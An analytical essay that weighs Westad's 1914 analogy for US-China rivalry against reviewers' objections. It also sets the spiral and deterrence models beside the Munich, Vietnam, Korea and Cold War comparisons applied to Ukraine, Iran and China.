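Germany lay between France and Russia. *Learning from history requires sophistication and skill* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) argues that China, by contrast, does not sit among rivals at the heart of a fragmented continent. Westad does see China as encircled, and *Lions of today, sheep of tomorrow* (2026), a review by the economist Branko Milanovic, lists unfriendly neighbours from Japan to Indonesia and India. But seas or the Himalayas separate China from most of them. China shares Germany's fear of encirclement, but not the fear of invasion from two sides that shaped the German war plan.

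The comparison between the United States and Britain is open to a different objection. Peter Slezkine, who interviewed Westad for the Stimson Center, pointed out that Britain was a small island beside a dangerous continent, while the United States could give up many distant commitments and still be safe. Westad agreed and counts this as a reason for hope, though he fears that a sudden withdrawal would tempt China to use force.

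Slezkine also asked why China could not be the United States of 1900, which overtook Britain without fighting it. Westad answered that an ocean separated America from the main quarrels of that time, whereas China's possible flashpoints are close to its own borders. This answer is weaker than it looks, because Britain and the United States quarrelled over Venezuela's border in 1895 and over Alaska's a few years later, both on America's side of the ocean, and Britain largely gave way. The important question may be whether the established power will leave a region to its rival, and the United States has been much less willing to do that in East Asia than Britain was in the Americas.

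Russia's part in the analogy matters most, because Westad blames the First World War on Germany's "fatal alliance with Austria". The political scientist Fred Lawson, reviewing the book in *The Coming Storm*, accepts that Russia may be as rickety as Austria-Hungary was, but argues that its army is strong enough that Beijing feels no pressure to rescue it. He thinks this is why the war in Ukraine has not drawn in others. In early July 1914, by contrast, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary even if that meant war with Russia. Milanovic offers some evidence for Westad's view, reporting that a Chinese political scientist once told him Putin had "hijacked China's foreign policy". That is serious harm to China, though much less than joining a war would cause.

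The comparison of India to France is the weakest. France had been Russia's ally since the 1890s and would have fought Germany beside it. India has no alliance with the United States, and in September 2026 Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted both Putin and Xi at a summit in New Delhi. Westad also compares India to Russia, saying that Beijing fears India's growth as Berlin feared Russia's. Both comparisons may be true, but they lead to different expectations, because Germany's fear of Russia was a reason to fight early.

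No country on the list corresponds to Serbia. Milanovic observes that Ukraine would match it rather well, with Europe as France, but that Westad avoids this comparison because he thinks the United States and China will compete in East Asia. The choice resembles the one Spellman and Holyoak's students made between Roosevelt and Churchill. Both comparisons are consistent, but Milanovic's directs attention to Ukraine and Westad's to Taiwan.

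Westad calls Taiwan "Alsace, Bosnia, and Belgium rolled into one". In 1914, France still resented losing Alsace, an assassination in Bosnia set off the crisis, and the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war. A chain of alliances spread the conflict from Bosnia to Belgium. A war over Taiwan would need no such chain, because China would attack the island directly and the United States would have to decide at once whether to defend it.

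### What has changed since 1914

Nuclear weapons are the largest difference between 2026 and the years before 1914. Lawson complains that Westad mentions them only in passing, although they may help stop leaders from letting regional wars grow. He finds it striking that they are absent from Westad's scenarios for fighting over Taiwan, the Himalayas and the South China Sea. In a Foreign Affairs review reposted by Kritik Bakış, Elizabeth Samet quotes Westad's reply to this kind of argument. He sees "almost no evidence" that today's destructive weapons will make war impossible.

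Nuclear weapons don't make a great-power war impossible, but the analogy with 1914 requires more than the possibility of war. Many leaders in 1914 expected a short war that would leave their countries standing, and some thought they could win it. Nobody could reasonably expect that of a nuclear war, so leaders should be more reluctant to take the last steps toward one. Lawson cites Robert Jervis's warning that policymakers keep treating nuclear weapons as ordinary explosives with bigger blasts. A leader might also take more risks in a local war because he is confident that nobody will dare to escalate.

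Today's alliances resemble those before 1914 somewhat more than they did in 2014. Medcalf (2014), an Australian security analyst, saw no two contending alliance systems in Asia and no present-day Serbia or Austria ready to entangle a larger ally. The Lowy Institute's *Dangerous history multipolarity*, another early discussion, suggested that the parallel would become more compelling if China cultivated allies such as North Korea, Pakistan, Iran or Russia. Since then, Russia and North Korea have signed a defence treaty, and North Korean troops have fought for Russia against Ukraine. China has grown closer to Russia and Iran but has not promised to fight for them.

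Westad admits that Washington's alliances in Europe and East Asia are far firmer than the Triple Entente, the loose grouping of Britain, France and Russia. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?* reports that he counts alliances and international institutions among the advantages that leaders lacked before 1914. A firm alliance makes an attack on a member less likely, but it also makes the war more likely to spread if an attack comes anyway.

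The last difference is mobilisation timetables, which were a large part of why the July 1914 crisis moved so fast. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its plan required going through Belgium to defeat France in about six weeks, while the slower Russian army was still assembling. Every day that Russia mobilised without a German response used up part of the six weeks. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on it two days later. When the Kaiser asked that day whether the army could turn east and leave France alone, Moltke told him it could not.

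No government seems to have a plan of this kind today. China would need weeks to assemble an invasion fleet, and satellites would see it, but Xi could send the ships home without exposing China to invasion. Missile crews don't need railway timetables. Leaders may still face time pressure, because missiles can destroy ships and airfields in the first hours of a war, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. The Claremont reviewer compares railways and telegraphs with artificial intelligence on the battlefield, which could also leave leaders less time to decide. This is an important similarity to 1914, but the pressure would matter after a crisis had become military, whereas the timetables of 1914 turned a diplomatic crisis into a war.

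### Will the regional wars merge?

Two other well-known warnings of 2026 depend less on matching today's countries to the powers of the past. In *'Russia Is Behaving Like A Rogue State'*, an interview with Vazha Tavberidze for Radio Free Europe, the Canadian historian Margaret MacMillan said that increasingly interconnected wars are raising the risk of a wider one. In September she told a Canadian magazine that today's world has echoes of the lead-up to both world wars and that governments can still avoid catastrophe, according to *World War Three* (Foot, 2026).

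Gideon Rachman, the chief foreign affairs commentator of the Financial Times, compared the present with both 1914 and 1939 in October. The most detailed account is a Greek summary, Madata.GR's *Financial Times* (2026). Missile attacks had closed Riyadh's airport, Russian strikes had killed more than 100 civilians in Ukraine, Poland was warning of Russian attacks inside the European Union, and China was holding live-fire exercises. Rachman's main worry is miscalculation. If an attack killed people in a NATO country, much would depend on whether Moscow had expected the allies to respond decisively. A month later, Rachman (2026) wrote in Der Spiegel that Russia, China and the United States all see the world as divided into spheres of influence.

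Slezkine objected to Westad that if the world were following the path of 1914, Russia and China would have joined the war in Iran, and China would have joined the fighting between India and Pakistan. Instead, nearly all these wars have stayed where they began. Westad replied that this is "almost exactly what happened before 1914", when the Boer War and the Balkan Wars also stayed local. In Feinberg, Westad and Patja (2026), *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'*, he recalls that the Kaiser lost his temper in July 1914 when officials called him back from a sailing holiday over a Balkan crisis. The Kaiser said he had seen thirteen such crises and had always been able to contain them.

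The story is a good warning against complacency, and the Kaiser himself erred by relying on a bad analogy. But because Westad counts containment as a similarity to 1913, no number of contained wars can weaken the argument he draws from it. To make the claim testable, he would have to name signs that the wars are joining up, such as one great power fighting openly on the side of another. North Korea's troops in the war against Ukraine are a modest sign of this, though China's absence from the Iran war is evidence against it.

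The Lowy Institute's *Stop declaring World War III* challenges the idea that a single event starts a world war. The Second World War began in 1937 for many Chinese, in 1939 for Europeans and in 1941 for Americans, and separate conflicts became linked over several years. People waiting for another Sarajevo might overlook such a process while it is happening.

### Parallels, or a theory?

Reviewers disagree about how precise the analogy must be. The harshest review appeared in Law & Liberty, and Kritik Bakış reposted it as *Are We Back to 1914?* (2026). The reviewer thinks that Westad weakens his comparisons by repeatedly hedging them, and that his book improves when it turns from 1914 to present flashpoints. The reviewer also finds it misleading to liken Xi's "authoritarian instincts" to those of the hot-tempered Kaiser Wilhelm II.

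Westad told Michael Feinberg in a Lawfare interview that he has never thought Xi Jinping and Kaiser Wilhelm similar, and that the comparison came from an illustrator who drew Xi morphing into Wilhelm for one of his articles. He sees more of the Kaiser's impulsiveness in Donald Trump, whose country the analogy matches with Britain. Impulsive leaders may well make a crisis more dangerous, but that applies to leaders of any country, so it doesn't support matching China with Germany and the United States with Britain.

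The Lowy Institute's reviewer defends Westad's broad parallels, arguing that it would miss the point to call them superficial because the book offers "parallels, not comparisons" and does not try to uncover laws. Read this way, *The Coming Storm* uses 1914 mainly to suggest possibilities. It makes readers more alert to pride, fear and haste, which requires very little resemblance between the two periods.

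The defence does not cover everything in the book. Westad writes that a clear and public British commitment to France and Russia was "the only factor that could have prevented a world war" after Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. This is a causal claim, and he draws policy from it. As Milanovic notices, it also conflicts with Westad's support for the American policy of leaving China unsure whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, because he blames Britain for the same kind of ambiguity. Westad could answer that Taiwan's leaders might act recklessly if they were sure of American help. But then the British lesson holds only where a promise would not encourage a smaller ally to act recklessly, and France and Russia were not small powers like Taiwan.

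Milanovic adds that Britain had perhaps 48 hours to make its position clear, and that in a war over Taiwan the United States might have one hour. The reviewer in Domino Theory sees another conflict between Westad's lessons, because an explicit guarantee to Taiwan would provoke China to retaliate, which would damage the communication between governments that Westad also recommends.

### Fischer's 1914 and Clark's 1914

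These contradictions partly reflect a dispute among historians about why the war happened. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders urged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly risked a European war because they wanted Germany to become a world power. His book, published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, relied heavily on a programme of annexations and economic domination that the chancellor's office drew up in September 1914. Critics answered that Germany had already been at war for five weeks by then, so the programme might show what leaders hoped to gain from a war they had not planned. Fischer later put more weight on the 1912 meeting at which Moltke asked for an early war.

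Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility much more widely. Clark described Serbian officers who helped the assassins, Russian leaders who began military preparations early, and French leaders who encouraged them. He portrayed the decision-makers in every capital as watchful but said they did not see what they were about to cause. Nye's *Sleepwalking to War with China* (2021) follows Clark, saying that all the great powers expected a short third Balkan war. Westad borrowed the word "sleepwalking" for an earlier essay on the United States and China, but according to China-U.S. Focus, the essay took its history from Paul Kennedy's study of how Britain and Germany became enemies rather than from Clark.

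| | If Fischer is right | If Clark is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the war | German leaders deliberately risked it to gain power | Leaders in several capitals took risks without seeing where they led |
| Present danger | A government decides that force will pay | A local crisis pulls in governments that don't want a great war |
| What to watch | Aims, war plans and a favourable date | Vague promises, reckless allies and slow or confused messages |
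| Advice | Make commitments clear and keep strong forces | Talk, allow time, restrain allies and end small wars |
| Cost of choosing the wrong 1914 | Arming may frighten a rival that wanted peace | Restraint may encourage a rival that wanted war |

The Kaiser's proposal of 28 July shows how much depends on the choice. After reading Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, he decided that there was no longer a reason for war and proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then negotiate. According to the review in Domino Theory, Westad says that German officials made sure Vienna did not hear of this in time, and he concludes that failures of communication can do as much harm as deliberate escalation. Fischer's readers would answer that the officials held the message back on purpose. A direct line between leaders, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, helps when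 messages are lost or delayed by accident, but it is much less useful when an official delays them on purpose.

The evidence about Britain supports a view between the two. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stay out if France and Germany fought. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, then pressed Vienna to accept mediation. This suggests that he had been gambling on British neutrality, and that an earlier warning might have changed his policy. Germany still declared war on Russia on 1 August. Many historians describe Germany's policy as a calculated risk, in which its leaders wanted a local victory, thought they could probably get it without a great war, and were willing to fight one if they were wrong.

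Westad's fear about China is closest to this middle view. He told the Stimson Center that Chinese leaders would be strongly tempted to use force where they believed it would not lead to a larger war. If he is right, the most useful advice from 1914 is to dispel that belief while leaving Beijing a way to back down, which combines advice from both columns of the table. The right mix depends on what Chinese leaders want, which we can't learn by studying Bethmann Hollweg.

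The historians are closer than the table suggests on whether the war could have been avoided. Maurer (2014), in *A Rising Power & the Coming of a Great War*, blames leaders' poor choices rather than forces beyond their control, and MacMillan (2014), in *Was World War I Inevitable?*, asks people not to start by assuming that the war had to happen.

### The warnings of 1979 and 2014

Decades before Westad, the political scientist Miles Kahler compared the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union to the years before 1914. His article, "Rumors of War: The 1914 Analogy", appeared in Foreign Affairs in the winter of 1979–80. Kahler himself cautioned, in a line quoted in the Law & Liberty review, that playing with analogies is "at best an imprecise exercise, at worst a polemical game". The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in September 1983 its satellite system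 mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. But in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty to destroy missiles, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up.

In January 2014 the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, told journalists at Davos that the rivalry between Japan and China resembled that between Britain and Germany before the First World War, and that trade had not prevented that war. Rachman was one of the journalists who reported the remarks. Japanese officials later said that an interpreter had added the words about a "similar situation". MacMillan had published her own comparison, *The Rhyme of History*, with Brookings a few weeks before Abe spoke, and Allison's two lists of seven appeared in the summer of 2014. Steven Miller wrote in *The Sarajevo Centenary* that the essays he was introducing on 1914 and the rise of China revealed at least as many differences as similarities.

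Abe and Xi met in Beijing that November, after their governments had agreed on wording that let each keep its own view of the disputed islands. The two countries still dispute the islands but have not fought. War began instead in Ukraine, where Russia seized Crimea a few weeks after Abe spoke. That war grew much larger in 2022 but remained regional.

The warnings from Kahler, Abe and MacMillan were not necessarily wrong just because no great-power war followed. None of the three gave a probability, and a danger can be real without leading to war. Suppose someone who issued such a warning put the yearly chance of a great-power war at 2 percent, while a sceptic put it at 0.2 percent. Twelve years passed between Kahler's article and the end of the Soviet Union, and another twelve between Abe's remark and 2026. The chance of getting through those 24 years without such a war would be about 62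 percent on the first estimate and 95 percent on the second. Peace was therefore only about one and a half times as likely on the sceptic's estimate. A person who began undecided between the two estimates would now give the sceptic's about a 60 percent chance of being right.

Being reminded of 1914 may also have made leaders more careful. There is some evidence of this for Kennedy in 1962, but none that the comparison helped Abe and Xi reach their agreement.

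In 2014, writers likened the present to the years before 1914 by pointing to rising powers, nationalism and close trade. Writers point to the same features in 2026, though the great powers did not fight one another in the years between. Each peaceful period with these features makes them weaker evidence that war is coming. This objection does not apply to a warning that cites something new since 2014, such as North Korean troops fighting for Russia.

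### Can the warning make war more likely?

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former defence official, responded to the comparisons of January 2014 by warning readers about analogies with "a whiff of inevitability", even accurate ones, because believing that war is inevitable can help cause it. Moltke had reasoned in this way. A general who is sure that war will come only has to decide when to fight, and will choose the time when the odds are best. Nye (2020) applied the point to the two causes that Thucydides named, a rival's growth and the fear of it. He thinks Americans can do little about China's growth but can avoid exaggerating their fears.

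He objected only to the version of the 1914 analogy in which large forces make the outcome certain. A year later he was calling 1914 a more worrying comparison than the Cold War. His objection does not apply to Clark's account, in which leaders sleepwalked into a war they could have avoided.

The mechanism works fully only when two governments are involved. The National Interest's *China and America* describes a "perception spiral" before 1914, in which British officials and citizens came to see Germany as implacably hostile. Samet quotes a similar passage from Westad, who writes that Beijing and Washington each treat everything the other does as proof of aggressive intentions. If American officials prepare for a war they think certain, Chinese officials will notice the preparations and may draw the conclusion Moltke drew about Russia.

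Some evidence suggests that readers turn warnings into forecasts. Feinberg, who worked on China at the FBI, recalls officials who bought Allison's book on rising and ruling powers and concluded that war with China was inevitable and that they should prepare for it. The book recommends ways to avoid war. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Coming Storm* opens with the claim that, according to Westad, "a replay of WWI is imminent". These are two anecdotes, and officials who already expected war may have read Allison as confirming their view.

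Westad told Slezkine that he had written "a warning, not a prophecy", and Samet reports that Westad does not think the 1914 war was inevitable. But Westad also told Slezkine that without the murder in Sarajevo, something else would probably have set off a war within a reasonable time. If he is right about that, and 2026 is like 1914, there is reason to expect war even if governments get through the next crisis safely.

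Whether the warning does harm depends on what its readers already think. Samet points out that Westad finds large numbers of people who expect a war sooner or later, but elsewhere describes a deeply held belief that such a war is highly unlikely. Hearing about 1914 may make complacent readers more careful, but it may make readers who already expect war readier to fight it. Samet thinks more people expect war than are complacent about it.

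For them, the useful part of the book is its account of ways to avoid war. In the most specific one Westad offered Feinberg, the United States would declare that it will never support Taiwan's independence, and China would declare that it will not attack unless Taiwan formally declares independence. In July 1914, Grey proposed a four-power conference, which Germany declined, and the Kaiser suggested that Austrian troops stop in Belgrade, but both proposals came only after Austria-Hungary had sent Serbia its ultimatum.

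## Why do 1914 and 1938 teach opposite lessons?

People who fear another 1914 usually want governments to reassure their rivals and threaten as little as possible, while people who fear another 1938 want governments to make credible threats and concede nothing under pressure. Each group thinks the other's advice could cause the war both want to avoid. In his 1976 book on perception, Robert Jervis traced the disagreement to two models of how wars begin, and political scientists still use them.

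### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the spiral model, two states mainly want to be safe, but neither can be sure of this about the other. One arms or issues a threat to protect itself. Its rival takes this as a sign of aggression and does the same, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, explains that governments don't notice the mistake because, when a threat makes the rival more hostile, they decide it was too mild and try a harsher one. States with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The standard example is 1914, when war followed years of Britain and Germany competing to build battleships and the continental powers enlarging their armies.

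In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and watches the others for weakness. A concession leads it to expect more concessions, so it makes a new demand. According to the handout, the two governments misjudge each other. The one that concedes wrongly expects to satisfy its rival, and when it finally decides to resist, the rival does not believe its warnings and goes too far. In the standard case, Britain and France gave Hitler the Sudetenland in 1938 and in March 1939 promised to defend Poland, but that summer Hitler still doubted that Britain would fight.

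Threats and concessions can each help or do harm, which gives four possibilities.

| | Concessions calm the rival | Concessions embolden the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats restrain the rival** | Either policy works | Only firmness works (the usual lesson of 1938) |
| **Threats provoke the rival** | Only conciliation works (the usual lesson of 1914) | Neither policy works |

The choice of analogy matters most in the two cells with dates in them, because there the wrong policy makes war more likely.

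Neither war fits its cell well. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, wrote that the models only approximate the cases that inspired them. He thought that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would still have had to fight him, but earlier and on better terms. The appeasers misread Hitler, and their critics did not see that only a war could stop him. That puts Hitler in the bottom right cell. Jervis suspected that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known that Britain, France and Russia would all fight, because its leaders thought time was against them. The more important mistake was about the war itself. He thought the emperors would have preferred to make concessions if they had known that it would last four years. If Fritz Fischer was right about German aims, 1914 may even belong in the deterrence model.

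### What does the other side want?

Jervis concluded that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about a particular state's intentions, and much less about how states behave in general. During the Cold War, an American who wanted to be tough on the Soviet Union and one who wanted to be conciliatory could agree that threats provoke a frightened state and that concessions encourage a greedy one. They disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was frightened or greedy.

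People draw opposite lessons from 1914 and 1938 because they start from different assumptions about the rival. Someone who says "this is 1938" assumes that the rival resembles Hitler, and the analogy supports the conclusion that concessions will fail only because of that assumption. Comparing the situation to 1914 means assuming that the rival would settle for security.

The events before the Iran war easily fit both assumptions. Rose (2026), in *Iran as Vietnam, Ukraine as Korea*, relates that Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 badly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Iran then began to rebuild its conventional forces. Israel and the United States feared that these forces would shield a new attempt to build a bomb, and they attacked again in February 2026. A believer in the spiral model sees a country that rearmed because it had just been bombed, while a believer in the deterrence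 model sees a government that never gave up its aims and was preparing to pursue them in safety. Benjamin Netanyahu had already taken the second view in 2006, when he told an American audience, "It's 1938 and Iran is Germany."

Growing hostility does not prove that the spiral model applies, either. Jervis's example is Japan and the United States in the 1930s, whose exchange of threats ended with the American oil embargo and Pearl Harbor. He argues that the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its domination of China.

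Jervis thought that when governments misjudge intentions, they more often see too much hostility than too little. They know their own aims are peaceful and assume everyone else knows it too. As American troops approached the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them. Jervis's pattern is a reason to check claims of "another Munich" especially carefully, though he drew it from examples rather than a count of cases.

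### Evidence that does not depend on the analogy

In his 1976 book, Jervis advised people who disagree about policy to ask themselves what behaviour by a rival they would accept as evidence against their own view (quoted in Domsalla, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*). This is Alexander's question applied to the rival's aims.

The best evidence of a rival's aims comes from actions that would make a state with the opposite aims give up something it wants. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, sets out the reasoning. An aggressor can promise peace as easily as any other state, but it would lose something it wants by withdrawing an army or accepting limits on weapons. The MIT handout adds questions about the dispute itself, such as whether the rival's claims are legitimate and whether meeting its demands would make it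 stronger in the next dispute. Together, the two sources suggest a list like this one.

| Evidence | A state that mainly wants safety | A state that wants to expand | Germany in the 1930s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on its own forces | Accepts and keeps them | Avoids or breaks them | Left the disarmament talks in 1933 |
| Troops in weaker countries | Withdraws them when the danger passes | Sends them where it expects little resistance | Entered Austria in 1938 |
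| The reach of its claims | Stay within the reason it gives | Outgrow that reason | Claimed only German-speaking areas, then occupied Prague in 1939 |
| What it would gain | A border that is easier to defend | Land or industry that helps its next attack | Gained the Czech border fortifications in 1938 |

Even these signs can mislead, because a frightened state may seize land as a buffer, and an ambitious one may keep a treaty until it is ready to break it.

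Leaders also don't read such evidence the way the theory recommends. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 documents on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders and disagreed about which actions were informative. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told colleagues in September 1938 that the crucial question was whether Hitler really wanted to unite the Germans rather than dominate Europe. He based his answer mostly on meeting Hitler, who struck him as a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". His foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, was already losing confidence in Hitler, who had given Britain nothing and was dictating terms as if he had won a war.

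Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, did name a test of German intentions in advance. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany went back on its 1935 agreement to limit its navy. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, six weeks after his troops had entered Prague. Henderson's test was nearly useless because an aggressor had no reason to give that sign early.

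Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had decided by 1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence or reasoned better than the people who disagreed with him. Vansittart had distrusted Germany from the start. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, similarly distrusted the Soviet Union and kept the same view of its aims through all of Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions. An outsider could not have told from either man's certainty which of them was right.

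Because governments often can't settle the question in time, Jervis wanted them to choose policies that would not fail disastrously if they had misjudged the rival. He thought they should show credibly that they were willing both to fight and to consider the other side's interests. He admitted that neither officials nor scholars had worked out how to do this.

### What historians dispute about Munich

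In 1940 three British journalists published *Guilty Men*, which blamed Chamberlain and his colleagues for leaving the country unprepared for Hitler. Winston Churchill's memoirs made a similar case in 1948, and most politicians still have this version in mind. After the government opened its papers on the 1930s, many historians became more sympathetic to Chamberlain, whose military advisers had told him that Britain could not defend Czechoslovakia. In 1993 R. A. C. Parker reversed some of this sympathy by arguing that Chamberlain had alternatives, such as a stronger alliance against Germany, and rejected them because he believed in his own policy.

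One dispute is whether Britain gained useful time. In September 1938 the Royal Air Force had only about five squadrons of modern Hurricane fighters. A year later it had about 25 squadrons of Hurricanes and Spitfires, and radar stations along the coast to guide them. Britain won the air battle of 1940 with these defences. But Germany used the year to take over the Škoda arms works, and three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France in 1940 relied on Czech tanks. The Allies lost a Czech army of more than thirty divisions, and in August 1939 the Soviet Union made a pact with Hitler. Churchill thought the year had left Britain and France worse off against Germany, and the military historian Williamson Murray later argued the same in detail.

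In April 1938, Yarhi-Milo reports, the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany, at a steady rate of expansion, would not be prepared for war before January 1942. In early 1939 they were more optimistic about fighting Germany, even though the balance of forces had worsened for Britain. Chamberlain's private letters show that he trusted Hitler's promise, so whatever Britain gained from Munich was not his only reason for going.

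Historians also disagree about whether firmness would have stopped Hitler. In May 1938 he told his generals that he had decided to smash Czechoslovakia by force, yet on 28 September, as Britain mobilised its fleet, he agreed to a conference. In 1961 the historian A. J. P. Taylor portrayed him as an opportunist whom Western leaders had misled by giving way. Jervis notes that on almost any other view of Hitler, nobody could have deterred him.

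Politicians who cite Munich usually mean that a firm stand would have kept the peace. If Jervis is right, the only alternative Britain and France had was to fight sooner, so a leader who applies the lesson of 1938 has to defend starting a war, not just refusing a demand.

### How one lesson led to the next

British appeasement came partly from applying the lesson of 1914 to Hitler. Jervis notes that many British officials in the 1930s attributed German hostility to fear of encirclement, a way of thinking they had learned from the previous war. "Appeasement" was then a respectable word for settling a rival's grievances, and it became an insult only after the policy failed.

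The next generation applied the lesson of 1938, as Truman did in Korea and Eden did over the Suez Canal. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note that Lyndon Johnson wrote while deciding about Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Johnson wrote it only for himself, so it is better evidence that he believed in the analogy than anything he told reporters. Mike Mansfield, a senator and old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich.

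When South Vietnam fell, communists also took power in Laos and Cambodia, but not in Thailand. Jervis thinks one loss often leads to fewer others than states expect, because countries usually resist a growing power. Americans who remembered Vietnam then warned against the commitments that Munich had encouraged.

### Munich, Vietnam and Korea in the war in Ukraine

The three lessons in the argument about Ukraine concern different questions, so someone could consistently believe all of them. People cite Munich to predict what Russia will do if it gains territory, Vietnam to warn outsiders what they could lose by helping, and the Korean armistice to suggest how the fighting could stop.

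The Munich argument depends on what Russia wants. Supporters of the spiral model can point out that Russian leaders objected to NATO expansion for decades and in December 2021 demanded a legal guarantee against any more of it. Supporters of the deterrence model point to a July 2021 essay in which Vladimir Putin called Russians and Ukrainians one people, and to Russia's annexation in September 2022 of four Ukrainian regions it did not fully control. Finland joined NATO in 2023, which doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Russia moved troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. A government that chiefly feared a NATO attack would probably not have done this.

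This evidence suggests that Russia wants control over Ukraine and not only safety from NATO. It is much less informative about whether Russia would attack other countries, as the Munich analogy predicts and as Poland and the Baltic states most fear. Hitler revealed his wider aims when he took land that his own justification did not cover. An attack on Poland would be a comparable step, because Putin's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people does not cover it.

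The Munich argument is stronger on the MIT handout's question about resources. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications, and the rest of the country could not defend itself without them. In November 2025 an American peace plan proposed that Ukraine withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, including a chain of fortified cities. Withdrawal would make a later Russian attack easier, whatever Putin intended. The comparison applies only to concessions of fortified land, because a ceasefire on the existing front would leave Ukraine its defences.

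The argument from Vietnam is weaker, at least for the United States, which has sent Ukraine weapons and money but no combat troops. Russia fits the American role better, because it is a great power that has invaded a smaller country to control it, and its rivals are arming the defenders, as the Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam. Seen this way, the analogy suggests that Ukraine could win by outlasting its opponent, which supports continuing to send help. North Vietnam, however, did not have to hold a front line of hundreds of miles against a great power's army.

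### Iran as Vietnam, Ukraine as Korea

The most ambitious use of these cases is a May 2026 article in Foreign Affairs by Gideon Rose, a former editor of the magazine. He admits that the Iran and Vietnam wars differ in many ways, including the absence of American ground troops in Iran, but argues that they share a structure. Because "structures constrain policymakers' choices", he argues, similar wars should end in similar ways.

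| | Vietnam | Iran | Korea | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | The United States escalates to stop an ally's slow defeat | The United States and Israel attack to stop Iran rebuilding its forces | The North invades the South | Russia invades |
| Course | Hanoi refuses to give in, and American support falls | The government survives and restricts shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | A year of advances and retreats, then stalemate | A year of advances and retreats, then stalemate |
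| End | A deal in 1973 leaves the South's future open, and it falls in 1975 | Forecast: a deal that puts off the nuclear question | An armistice in 1953 near the existing front | Forecast: a lasting armistice near the existing front |

His causal argument about Iran is that a strong state attacks to prevent a gradual loss, without preparing for a long war. Its enemy has more at stake and bets that it can suffer longer. As costs rise and voters lose patience, the strong state first tries wild threats, as Richard Nixon did with his "madman theory", and then accepts an agreement that stops the fighting and postpones the issues the two sides cannot settle.

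In Ukraine, as in Korea, neither side can move the front much without losses it won't accept, so exhaustion eventually leads both to settle for the front where it stands. Rose expects the armistice to last because the armies will have lost so much for so little and will guard the line closely. He also expects great powers to overrule their partners, as Washington overruled Seoul in 1953 and Saigon in 1973.

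This is much better than a list of resemblances, because Rose explains why each stage leads to the next. The weakest part is his forecast that an armistice in Ukraine will last. In October 1953 the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea, and it has kept troops there ever since. If that commitment kept the peace, Ukraine would need a similar one, because exhaustion alone would not be enough. Rose partly blames South Vietnam's fall on an agreement that let communist forces stay in the areas they held, and on Congress's limits on further American action. An armistice on the present front would leave Russian forces inside Ukraine, so without outside guarantees it could resemble Vietnam in 1973 more than Korea in 1953.

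The Korean War also gives little idea of when the war in Ukraine might end. Rose notes that new Soviet leaders allowed the armistice to go ahead after Stalin's death. North Korea, the invader, depended on larger powers that could tire of the war. Russia is itself a great power, and no country has quite the influence over it that Moscow had over North Korea. Even in Korea, the talks lasted two years, though negotiators had expected a settlement within weeks.

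Other writers also compared the Iran war with Vietnam. The American Conservative's *The Doomed Road to Tehran* (2026) argues that the war has more in common with Vietnam than with Iraq. Takeyh's *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War?* compares Donald Trump with Lyndon Johnson and warns that the end of the war may be impossible to control. Rose had written earlier in the year that Trump had already moved from Johnson's role to Nixon's, and that at the same pace the intervention would be over within months. The comparisons with Johnson and Nixon lead to opposite forecasts because Johnson was at the start of a long war and Nixon was looking for a way out. As with McGeorge Bundy's memorandum on the French, the forecast depends on which year of the earlier war a writer matches with the present.

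### A new Cold War with China?

Niall Ferguson is among the best-known supporters of the idea that the United States and China are in a second Cold War. In an essay on the WWSG website, he recalls asking Henry Kissinger about it in Beijing in November 2019. Kissinger answered that they were "in the foothills of a cold war", and a year later he said they were in the "mountain passes". Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins, makes a more limited claim. According to Axios' *What the U.S. should learn from Cold War history* (2022), he acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect but thinks policymakers should study the original Cold War to avoid repeating its mistakes.

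The Cold War analogy usually suggests containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet system changed or broke down. For China this would mean stronger forces and alliances, limits on the export of advanced technology, and patience. But the Cold War lasted more than forty years, and people can use different parts of it to support different policies. In Foreign Affairs in 2024, Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, argued that the United States should aim for victory, as they believed Ronald Reagan had. Ferguson, in the same magazine that year, recommended détente, the relaxation of tension that Kissinger had pursued in the 1970s. The disagreement between the spiral and deterrence models therefore continues among people who use the Cold War analogy.

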